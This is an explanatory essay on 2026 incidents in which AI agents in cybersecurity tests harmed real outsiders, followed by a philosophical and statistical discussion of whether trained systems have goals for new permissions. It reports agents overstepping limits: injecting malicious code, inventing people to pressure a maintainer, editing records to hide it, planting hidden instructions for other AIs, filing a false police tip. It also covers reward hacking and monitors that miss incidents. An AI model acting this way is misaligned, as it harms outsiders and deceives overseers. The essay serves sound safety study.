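In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks it wanted to compare. To measure the most the models could do, AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download the tools they needed.

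In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was responsible for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Broken down by run, the results are:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
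| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

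AISI told the agents to solve the challenge but did not forbid them from using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope.

AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking, but it does not consider this a full explanation. In some runs where the agent took unsanctioned actions, it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Even then, an agent that lacked a constraint against attacking outsiders might do so if it found the intended method too hard or wasn't sure it would work.

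No agent tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI's agents did harm with access that people had deliberately given them, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained internet access for themselves.

AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents understood that their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes written reasoning in which one agent concluded that the software platform was probably real. The same agent appears to have decided that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

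The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The comparison fits cases where an instruction leaves out a constraint, because the genie in the stories grants the wish as worded and ignores what the person would obviously not want.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet. Anthropic, by contrast, mistakenly told its models in some tests that they had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed.

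The models were told that the setting was a simulation and that they should retrieve a hidden piece of data, but their instructions did not limit where they could look. An outside company had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. The models therefore had internet access but false information about it.

Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

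- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognized that the company's systems were real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated.
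- An internal research model broke into one company's application, realized later that it was real, and stopped.

In its first explanation, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in an exercise. It also reported no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own.

In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, or a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

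The new evidence came largely from resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it sees. Such edits change the model's information but keep the model and its access the same. When Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognize that the results came from real systems.

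The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so Anthropic tested a different belief by adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack. With those clues, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. One was an exercise that no model could solve within its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would attack a real company.

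### Forms, fees and a false police report

Anthropic disclosed more cases on October 9, 2026, which were less dramatic and included several from tests unrelated to hacking. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but nothing explicitly barred it from submitting forms.

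The Russian technology site iXBT describes other cases in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real one. In another case, a university's online calculation service kept returning errors, so Claude Mythos Preview used a security flaw in the site to run the calculation. A third model got data from a government agency without paying the usual fee.

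Anthropic connects these cases to models' persistent tendency to look for workarounds when a task is impossible or a tool doesn't work, instead of stopping to report the problem. It also cautions that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives.

One case fits this pattern poorly. Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times although it was instructed to stop before the final confirmation. It had expected another screen to appear first. If that account is right, the model was trying to respect the limit but misunderstood what the button would do.

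### Which explanation fits best?

Four explanations could account for agents that behave well with few tools and badly with more. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Wider access releases a latent objective | Agents use the access for purposes unrelated to the task, even when the task is easy |
| The agent pursues its task without limits that it never needed before | The harm serves the task, is more common when the intended method fails, and becomes rarer when someone states the limits |
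| Safety training does not carry over from chat to tools | The same model refuses in chat what it does as an agent |
| The agent believes the setting is fictional | The harm stops once the agent has good evidence that its targets are real |

The incidents offer little evidence that the agents had a hidden goal unrelated to the task. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI also concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. One of them left messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and some later agents used accounts it had left behind, but this was to help solve the same challenge.

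The evidence against a latent interest in the score is weaker, since retrieving the hidden data both completes such an exercise and earns points. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a relevant experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

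The simulated opportunities in this comparison were the same but the training differed, so access alone can't explain the difference in behavior. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce conduct like that in the incidents, but not that it caused them. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

**An assigned task without limits** is the explanation that fits the most evidence. In most cases the harm served the task, and it often came after the intended method failed. The practice form would not load, the calculation service returned errors, and the research model could not reach its fictional target. PropensityBench created the same situation deliberately by breaking the safe tool. This explanation also predicts how Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorization, holding back more often when it had reason to think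 the target was off limits.

But some of these constraints were at least partly present. Mythos 5 recognized early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. The models in PropensityBench could nearly always say which tool they were not allowed to use. They seem to have treated the limit as something an important enough task could outweigh, or as a rule to explain away.

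The limits may also have been needed. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems including cheating and broken tasks. A model trained in such environments may have repeatedly had to choose between cheating and failing, and learned that cheating worked. If so, its good behavior elsewhere would reflect a lack of similar opportunities, and its training would already have affected what it would do with them. The incidents can't show whether wider access reveals an existing goal or helps create one.

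BrowserART and Chiang's web agent study provide the clearest evidence that safety training does not carry over from chat to agents, because they compare a model's behavior in both settings. In PropensityBench, renaming the harmful tool raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, even though the warnings stayed the same. A model that had learned to avoid harmful consequences should have been less affected by the new name.

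The explanation applies less directly to the incidents. AISI and Anthropic had asked their agents to carry out an attack as an exercise, so the agents had no reason to refuse the request itself. They needed to recognize when an action went beyond the exercise, and safety training that consists mainly of refusing bad requests would give a model little practice at this. Testing the explanation would require knowing what Mythos 5 would have said in chat about the same actions with the same background, and nobody has reported that.

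The models' belief that they were in a fictional setting probably contributed to the Anthropic incidents, since the company had told them that everything was simulated. But it can't explain all the incidents, because Opus 4.7 attacked a company it believed was real, and Mythos 5 acted in much the same way when there were clearer signs that its setting was real. The models also seem to have held this belief partly because it let them continue. If a model doubts evidence only when accepting it would mean stopping, correcting its belief once may not be enough, because it can find another reason to continue.

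The four explanations can also apply at the same time. An agent might be stuck on its task, give too little weight to outsiders, and decide that they are fictional because this removes its last reason to stop. That combination fits Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's test better than any single explanation.

Anthropic now recommends that testers state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions instead of claims. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to conclude that whatever it finds is part of the simulation. Testers could run the same exercise with each sentence and compare the results. A sharp drop in attacks with the instruction would support the missing-constraint explanation, since attacks would fall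 less if the model had a misaligned goal or gave instructions little weight.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate for ordinary use

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, though both come from cybersecurity tests that included Mythos 5 and lacked the usual safeguards.

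Much of the gap probably comes from what each organization counted. AISI gave internet access to every agent in its test, while Anthropic counted all runs in which a model could have obtained access, whether or not it found or needed the connection. AISI counted 19 actions of various kinds, while Anthropic's figure covers only break-ins at real organizations. Anthropic's first search also missed the records containing the fourth incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records, most of them not from cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but many of those records may come from models that had no opportunity to do anything similar.

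Neither set of incidents has a comparison group. AISI would have needed to run the same models on the same challenge without internet access to measure the effect of that access, counting attempts to reach outsiders as well as successes. It would also have needed some runs with explicit limits and some without to measure the effect of stating them. Its runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The 44 runs without incident are too few to rule out unsanctioned actions by the other five models. If each run had a 3 percent chance of an unsanctioned action, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none.

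How often an agent crosses a limit in ordinary use depends on how often it gets stuck with harmful options available, and how often it then crosses a limit. If it gets stuck this way in one task out of 1,000 and crosses a limit in 1 percent of those cases, the overall rate is one in 100,000 tasks. The incidents provide some evidence of how often agents cross limits once stuck, but only in hacking exercises where testers had removed safeguards and asked for an attack. They provide almost no evidence of how often agents get into that situation in ordinary use. Ordinary users rarely ask for attacks, but they give agents far more tasks than testers do.

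Monitoring normal work can show how often a model misbehaves as a share of all its outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions, or single outputs. A long task may need many outputs. At a rate of 0.01 percent, about 10 percent of tasks with 1,000 independent outputs would include at least one case. The figure also covers only the cases that the monitors can detect. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because they, like the model itself, accepted its argument that it was in a simulation.

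## Does a trained system have definite goals for options it has never had?

Before granting a system a new permission, a developer would like to know what the system wants to do with it. The system's past behavior may not reveal this. In some cases, the system may not yet have a goal that applies to the new option, because nothing in training gave it one.

### What behavior leaves open

Suppose a system earns 1 for each step it spends working, at a discount rate of 0.8. If it works forever, its total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. A locked door leads to a second room, and going through the door would end the run. Two reward functions agree about everything except the second room:

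| Reward function | One step of work | One idle step | Entering the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | +10 |
| R2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |

While the door is locked, working at every step is the best policy under both functions, so watching the system for longer doesn't show which one it maximizes. If an operator unlocks the door, a system that maximizes R1 leaves immediately for a reward of 10, and one that maximizes R2 keeps working for a total of 5.

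Even with the door open, a single choice shows only whether the system values the second room at more than 5. A system that keeps working might value it at 4 or at −10. Testers could narrow the range by changing the reward for work. If each step earned 3 instead of 1, working forever would be worth 15 instead of 5. A system that left when the reward was 1 and stayed when it was 3 must value the room at between 5 and 15.

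The same problem affects reward learning, in which researchers try to infer a reward function from data such as an expert's demonstrations. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formally describe the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data and analyze how it affects later uses of the inferred reward, such as choosing a policy.

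Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in R1 gives a different reward function, but the best choice from any set of options stays the same. Mistaking R2 for R1, however, stops being harmless once somebody opens the door.

A system can also gain a new option when an old action starts to have different consequences. Suppose a button lights a lamp half the time. One system values a lit lamp at 10 and an unlit one at 0, while another values pressing the button at 5 whether or not the lamp lights. Pressing is worth 5 on average to both, so both prefer another task worth 7. Then somebody repairs the button so that it always works. Pressing is now worth 10 to the first system, so it switches to the button. Pressing is still worth 5 to the second, so it stays with the other task. Giving an AI wider access often changes its options in this way. For example, an AI may always have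 been able to write purchase requests, but they had no effect until a company connected its messages to a payment system.

These examples assume that the system is good at choosing what it values. Without that assumption, its behavior is even weaker evidence of its goals. A system that picks the action with the highest R1 makes the same choices as one that picks the action with the lowest −R1, whichever doors are open. The second system's objective is −R1, the exact opposite of the first's, and it always picks the worst available action by that objective. No test of choices alone can distinguish the two, so anyone who says that the system "wants" to enter the second room is also assuming something about how rational it is.

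### An unknown answer and a missing one

A trained system may already have a definite goal for an option it has never had, even if we don't know what that goal is. It may also have no definite goal for that option yet, like a coin nobody has tossed, in which case there is nothing yet for us to find out.

Two simple programs could have identical records from working in the first room, yet differ in whether they have a goal concerning the second. One has a table of payoffs that already includes +10 for the second room, so it has such a goal, though an observer couldn't discover it from the record. The other has no entry for that room. When the door first opens, this program picks +10 or −10 at random, writes the number into its table, and follows it from then on. Until then, it has only a rule for acquiring a goal concerning the second room.

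A programmer could settle the matter by reading the tables. Large neural networks rarely store their objectives in such a readable form, so philosophers disagree about which facts would determine a network's goals.

### The case that dispositions are enough

One answer is that there is already a fact about a trained network's goal, because what it would do with a new option is already determined. Its parameters are fixed after training, so an exact input, with fixed values for the random numbers that help to pick each word, produces one particular output. This includes a message announcing a new permission. A system could therefore have a disposition to misuse a permission that nobody ever grants, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

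Philosophers call the underlying view dispositionalism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines desires and beliefs together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that a dispositionalist must therefore consider all of a system's behavioral dispositions. The systems that maximize R1 and R2 have the same record but different dispositions, so on this view they already have different goals while the door is locked.

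This position suits a developer's practical problem well. A developer who grants a system a permission needs to know what the system will do with it, regardless of what philosophers call the cause.

But a system can have dispositions without having a goal. A program that prints random letters has a definite output for every input once we fix its random numbers. For a system to have a goal, *AI Wellbeing* requires its dispositions to form the pattern we would expect from something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. One of its examples is a language agent (a language model with a memory and a way of acting) that works toward a Valentine's Day party. The agent's behavior counts as evidence of a desire because it belongs to a disposition to do whatever would tend to make the party succeed, given what the agent has observed. If a trained system's response to a new permission doesn't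 belong to such a pattern, the response is still definite, but it may not come from a goal.

Being disposed to acquire a goal is also different from having one. A newborn is already disposed to learn whichever language people speak around it, so it would learn French if it grew up in Paris, but it doesn't speak French yet. Similarly, a network might be certain to develop an interest in money after a month of managing a budget without having that interest on the first day.

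### Goals as the best explanation of behavior

Interpretationists also look at behavior, but ask what best explains it. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of what it does. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view requires only the right patterns in a system's overall behavior, not any particular kind of internal state.

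In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reject the idea that an AI's goals are just a useful fiction. They defend what they call objective interpretationism, the view that a system really has desires if the best theory of its behavior needs them. They compare desires with tectonic plates, which exist because the best theory of geology needs them to explain the data.

Pautz, in *Book Symposium*, discusses a version of interpretationism that the philosopher Robert Williams developed under the influence of David Lewis. Pautz is sympathetic to the general approach for some basic beliefs and desires, but has several worries about Williams's version. He illustrates it by imagining that we travel back in time to interpret Sally, a human ancestor who lived before language. We could fairly easily infer her desires for food and shelter from what she does. Now suppose we ask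 whether she would like a bank account. She would need so much teaching before she could use one that her answer might depend mostly on the teaching. It seems more natural to say that she has no preference yet than that she has one we can't discover.

By the same reasoning, an interpretationist can say that a question about a system's goal has no answer when two descriptions explain everything the system does and would do equally well, since nothing else could make one of them correct. R1 and R2 predict different behavior at an open door, so they do not tie in this way. Describing a system as maximizing R1 or as minimizing −R1 predicts the same behavior, but an interpretationist can appeal to rationality to choose between the two descriptions, since it makes more sense to describe a system as competently pursuing one goal than as always failing to achieve its opposite.

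A system's goals are harder to interpret when it has few options. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that models which only produce text have too few ways of acting to have desires. They reply that some models control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can direct a robotic arm to pick up a bag of chips. They add that text is a rich enough medium, because we would not deny that a person who could act only by writing had beliefs and desires. Coding agents strengthen the case that models can have desires, since they break a goal into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails.

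However, Goldstein and Levinstein see several problems with attributing lasting goals to such agents. Users supply the goals, the agents often forget everything between sessions, and the influences on their behavior, from early training to the latest instruction, have no clear order of priority. They conclude that the question is still open. If an agent's goals come mostly from its instructions, it may have no goal for a permission that its instructions don't mention.

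### Looking for the goal inside the network

A third position, representationalism, holds that a system wants something only if it represents that thing internally and the representation plays the right part in producing its behavior. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are prominent defenders. This approach could settle questions that past behavior leaves open. In the maze where every door is red, for example, researchers might find that the value the agent assigns to a route depends on an internal representation of redness and not on one of doors. They would then know, before the agent ever saw a blue door, that it seeks red things.

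One experiment shows that internal representations can apply to situations missing from training. Li and colleagues (2023), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. They then trained probes, small programs that predict facts from a network's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent. Every game starts with one of four moves, and in one version of the experiment the researchers left out of the training data all the games that began with one of them. The model played equally well after that opening.

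This is evidence that a network can represent facts about positions it has never seen. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the model only had to apply the rules to new positions, and representing the state of the board doesn't determine which outcome a system would prefer.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers makes the related point that knowing which features are active inside a system is not enough to know its goals. For example, an internal representation of a grader doesn't by itself show that a system wants a high score. Researchers would also have to suppress that representation, as Anthropic did in Claude Fable 5, and see whether the system's choices change as they would if it wanted a high score.

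*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a draft from 2026, objects that reading goals from internal representations alone is too fragile. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think it is unclear whether a representation counts as a belief or desire at all if it guides behavior under one prompt and has no effect under another. They still think representationalists have the easier task in the long run, because researchers have complete access to the inside of a language model and much less behavioral evidence about it than they have about people.

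Complete access to a system might also show that it contains nothing about an option it has never had. Reading the second program's table, for example, would have shown that it had no entry for the second room. A representationalist could then say that the system has no goal for that option, even if it will certainly do something when the door opens.

### A reward-seeker with no reward to seek

The three positions differ more clearly in a realistic case. Suppose training has produced a reward-seeker, and its developers deploy it with fixed parameters. Nobody scores its work and nothing it does will be reinforced, so the reward it pursued throughout training no longer exists.

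Redwood Research sees "genuine ambiguity" about what such a system would do, and calls its behavior "quite underdetermined" if the system gets striking evidence that there is no reward. The system might act as though it could still be in training, or it might fall back on other motives. Developers might avoid the problem by continuing to train the system while people use it.

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of system by how they treat the possibility that they are in training. A system that "conditions" on being in training does whatever would be best if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. The other kind gives less weight to its interest in reward as it becomes more confident that it has left training.

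For example, suppose that an AI doing research can spend its last hour polishing a summary or looking for hidden errors. Polishing would earn a reward of 1 in training, while looking for errors would earn 0.6 because graders seldom notice the result. The AI also has a weak wish to be helpful, which makes looking for errors worth an extra 0.1. If q is the probability it gives to being in training, the two kinds of system compare:

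| Kind of system | Polish the summary | Look for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on being in training | 1 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Does not condition | q | 0.6q + 0.1 |

The first always polishes, while the second polishes when q is above 0.25 and looks for errors when q is lower. If q never fell below 0.25 in training, both earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either. Redwood Research expects conditioning to have some advantage in general, because a system without it may slack off when it wrongly thinks training is over. But the advantage could be small if, during training, the system was never as confident that training was over as it later becomes in deployment.

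In this example, losing interest in reward makes the AI more useful. If its second motive had been a slight interest in long-term power instead of helpfulness, the same change would have made it more dangerous.

A dispositionalist would say that the two systems differ before deployment, since they would act differently at a q of 0.1. On this view, "underdetermined" describes what we can learn from training and the record, while each network has definite dispositions.

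An interpretationist would look for a pattern in the system's behavior. If the system behaves in deployment as it did in training, at least two descriptions fit. It may want reward and assume that it could still be in training, or it may want to produce the kind of work that graders approve of. We would expect different behavior under the two descriptions if the system gained control of its score, because only a system that wants reward would have a reason to change the record. If its behavior in deployment showed no pattern, an interpretationist could conclude that it has no definite goal there.

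A representationalist would check whether the system still internally estimates the reward for each action and uses those estimates to choose. If it does, it remains a reward-seeker even though it will never receive any reward. If it doesn't, other internal states must be guiding its choices, and researchers would have to find them.

A trained system may not have a definite goal for a new option, because the concepts it learned in training may not clearly apply. Redwood Research notes that reward and similar concepts fit many situations poorly, and asks how an AI would interpret having full control of the reward process. Suppose every reward in training was between 0 and 1, and the system can now rewrite the scale. It could set its reward to 1, or raise the maximum and set its reward to 1,000. In training, "a higher number" and "as close as possible to a perfect score" always favored the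 same actions, so the system might have a clear internal representation of reward that doesn't distinguish between them.

For a network with fixed parameters, the immediate response to losing its reward is probably the most definite part, because there is a fact about how often it would polish the summary when given a particular prompt. It is less certain which goal that response expresses, and even less certain where the system would end up after thinking about its situation. Redwood Research suggests that the answer may be unclear even to the AI.

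### Variation across prompts and training runs

A response is better evidence of a goal if it persists through changes that shouldn't matter to the goal. Suppose testers unlock the second room and announce it in ten different ways. A system whose goal is to be in the room should enter after every announcement it can interpret. If it enters only when the message contains the word "unlocked", it may have just learned to respond to that word. Testers can also block the usual route and provide another. A system with the goal should take the new route if it is worth the effort, while a system with only a habit of using the old route would probably stop.

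Language models often fail the first kind of test. Goldstein and Levinstein report that slight changes to a question can produce very different behavior, and they consider this potentially the most serious objection to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

Each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, so that a model has the goal of winning while it plays chess and no goals about chess while it writes a poem. Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he attributes "quasi-desires" to entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. If this is right, a model could have no single goal for how to use a new permission even if many of its conversations each have one, and a company that grants the permission grants it to all of those conversations.

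Their other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different outputs. For example, a model that tells one user to save money and another to spend it may be telling each of them what they want to hear.

Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, describe a method that could help compare these replies. They treat a language model as an economic agent, infer the preferences that best explain its choices, and then test how those preferences change when they reword or reframe the decision, ask the model to adopt a persona, or change its internal states directly. A preference for some resource that appeared under only one persona shouldn't be attributed to the model in general, but if it persisted across every persona and rewording, that would be stronger evidence of a stable goal. This approach still depends on choices the model can make or imagine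 making, and a model's answer about an imaginary bank account may not match what it does with a real one.

Randomness in training is another source of variation. Developers usually start from random parameters and present the training data in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. If the second room never appears in training, networks trained from different seeds could all learn to work in the first room but value the second differently, because nothing in training pushes them to value it the same way.

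Variation between seeds is easy to confuse with the lack of a definite goal. Suppose developers train 100 networks from different seeds, open the door, and test each network with many wordings. In total, the networks enter the room half the time. That could happen in two ways:

| Result | Within one network | Between networks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks always enter and 50 never do | Consistent | Different | Each network has a definite response, which training by itself did not settle |
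| Every network enters half the time | Inconsistent | Similar | Training reliably produces networks with no settled response |

In the first case, a developer could learn a great deal by testing the network it plans to use, but almost nothing by testing a different one, even if both came from the same training process and had equally good records. In the second case, tests of one network are a good guide to the others, but no amount of testing will give a simple yes-or-no answer about how a network will behave.

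An inconsistent response can do as much damage as a consistent one. A system that leaks a password in half of its conversations is dangerous whether or not it has a goal, but knowing that it has one lets us predict more of its behavior. If its goal is to leak the password, we should expect it to look for other channels when someone blocks the first, and to keep trying as long as the attempts seem worthwhile. Blocking one channel may be enough if the leak depends on incidental wording.

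### Does access reveal a goal, settle one or create one?

When a system misbehaves after gaining a new permission, it may have had the goal all along, hidden by its good behavior. The permission could also have made an undecided goal definite, or led the system to form a new one. These explanations differ in when they predict the misbehavior will begin and which copies of the system will show it.

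If the permission revealed a goal the system already had, fresh copies of the system should pursue that goal as soon as they have the permission. They should do so across different wordings, without a long period of reflection or further training. Researchers might also find an internal representation of the goal that already influenced the system's choices. Suppressing that representation should then reduce the misbehavior. In this case, the system's earlier record was good because it lacked the opportunity to misbehave.

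If training left the goal open, fresh copies of the system should differ at first, and small accidents should affect what each does later. The program that fills in a missing table entry at random is an extreme example. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning copies different first experiences with the permission. For instance, half might first use a budget to pay a supplier, and the other half to buy themselves more computing power. If the two groups later pursue different goals when they have the same options, the first experience helped to settle the goal.

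Language models can show a mild form of this effect. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which models played the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to propose a more generous split if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's proposals stayed the same, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. The order in which a model gets its options can therefore affect how it uses them. The study doesn't show that either model acquired a lasting goal, and playing the first role may just have given the model information about how the game works.

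A system might also start with no interest in an option and become interested after thinking about its situation. Redwood Research describes several ways this could happen to a fitness-seeker during deployment. An ambitious assignment might give it a reason to seek large effects on the world. Covering up a mistake might give it a reason to hide the cover-up too, with each step making discovery worse for the system. Or, with no reward left to pursue, it might consider what to pursue instead.

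If a system forms the goal only by reflecting once it has the option, copies that must act immediately should show little interest in the option, and copies that have time to reason about their aims should show more. Testers would need to give some copies the same amount of time to think about an unrelated problem, since a copy with more time might discover a better way to serve a goal it already had. Comparing the conclusions that different copies reach would also help. If they nearly always agree, the original system had a strong tendency to form that goal, and a dispositionalist might say that the difference between revealing the goal and creating it is small. If they reach many different conclusions, it makes little sense to say that the system had any one of those goals from the beginning.

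A goal that reflection creates could matter even if it is very rare. If one copy in 100,000 forms an ambitious goal, a company that runs a million copies independently should expect about ten to do so. The goal could then spread through shared notes. Redwood Research's example of a trait spreading between instances is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That trait was a strange persona rather than a goal, and it may have spread partly because people kept asking about it, so the case is at most weak evidence that a goal could spread in the same way.

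If developers keep training a system after giving it a new permission, the training can reward new uses of that permission and so create a goal the system didn't have before. The best way to check for this is to compare the system with a copy saved before the additional training. Suppose the saved copy leaves a large budget unspent and the later version spends it on itself. If the saved copy had the same access and understood what the budget could do, the additional training probably changed the system's objective or taught it a habit.

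Comparing the saved copy with the later version can mislead if the saved copy lacked the skill to spend the money, because training may have added only that skill. Testers could give both versions a simple button that makes the purchase. If the saved copy presses it, it was already interested before the training. If it doesn't, and the later version presses the button under many different descriptions, the goal more likely came from the training.

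## How much does good behavior under narrow access show about wider access?

A developer deciding whether to grant a system a permission has only a record of how the system behaved without it. The record's value as evidence depends on how likely a system with a harmful objective would have been to behave the same way.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent probability that a system has a harmful latent objective. Let q be the share of runs in which such an objective would visibly affect behavior under present access, and let n be the number of runs so far, all of them clean. If runs are independent, and a system without the objective always behaves well, Bayes' rule gives:

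probability of a harmful objective = 0.1 × (1 − q)^n / (0.1 × (1 − q)^n + 0.9)

| Share of runs in which the objective would show (q) | After 30 clean runs | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7.6% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

Suppose the probability that a system is harmful starts at 10 percent, and q is the chance that a harmful system would show its objective in any one run. If q is zero, harmful and harmless systems are both certain to produce a clean record, so the probability stays at 10 percent however long the record gets. If q is 1 percent, a harmful system has only about a 5 percent chance of 300 clean runs in a row, so a record that long lowers the probability to about 0.5 percent.

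Developers rarely know how often a system with a harmful objective would show it in testing. Suppose they start with a 10 percent probability that a system has a harmful objective, and think that half of such systems would show it in 1 percent of runs and the other half never would. After 300 clean runs, the probability falls to about 5.5 percent, and no number of further clean runs can bring it below about 5.3 percent. Runs also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. If the 300 runs cover only ten kinds of task, and every harmful system would show its objective in 1 percent of kinds, they provide about as much evidence as ten independent runs and lower the probability only from 10 to 9.1 percent.

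Harmless systems make mistakes too, so one incident need not be alarming. Say a harmful system misbehaves in 1 percent of runs and a harmless one in 0.1 percent. An incident in the only run so far would raise the probability that the system is harmful from 10 to 53 percent. One incident in 300 runs would lower it from 10 to about 7 percent, because a harmful system would probably have misbehaved more often.

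*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers tests that observe only a model's outputs, applied to models that behave differently in a context that is rare in testing and common in deployment. If each of m tests has a chance ε of containing that context, the expected number of exposures is m × ε. The paper argues that such tests cannot reliably estimate the risk in deployment unless this number grows well beyond a small constant. With 300 tests and a 1-in-300 chance for each, the expected number is 1, and there is a 37 percent chance that the context never comes up. If the context is a permission that no test includes, the expected number is zero. These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that real models usually behave this way.

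### Small temptations, near misses and stated reasoning

A harmful objective can show even under narrow access. A system that can't edit its score record may still be able to claim that it ran a test it skipped. If a harmful objective would make it give in to such small temptations half the time, five tempting runs without a lapse would lower the probability that it has one from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. That is a bigger drop than 300 ordinary runs give when q is 1 percent.

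A system that shows restraint in small matters may not show it in large ones, because it may pass up a small gain but take a large one at the same odds. Training may also have punished the same small lapses that testers look for.

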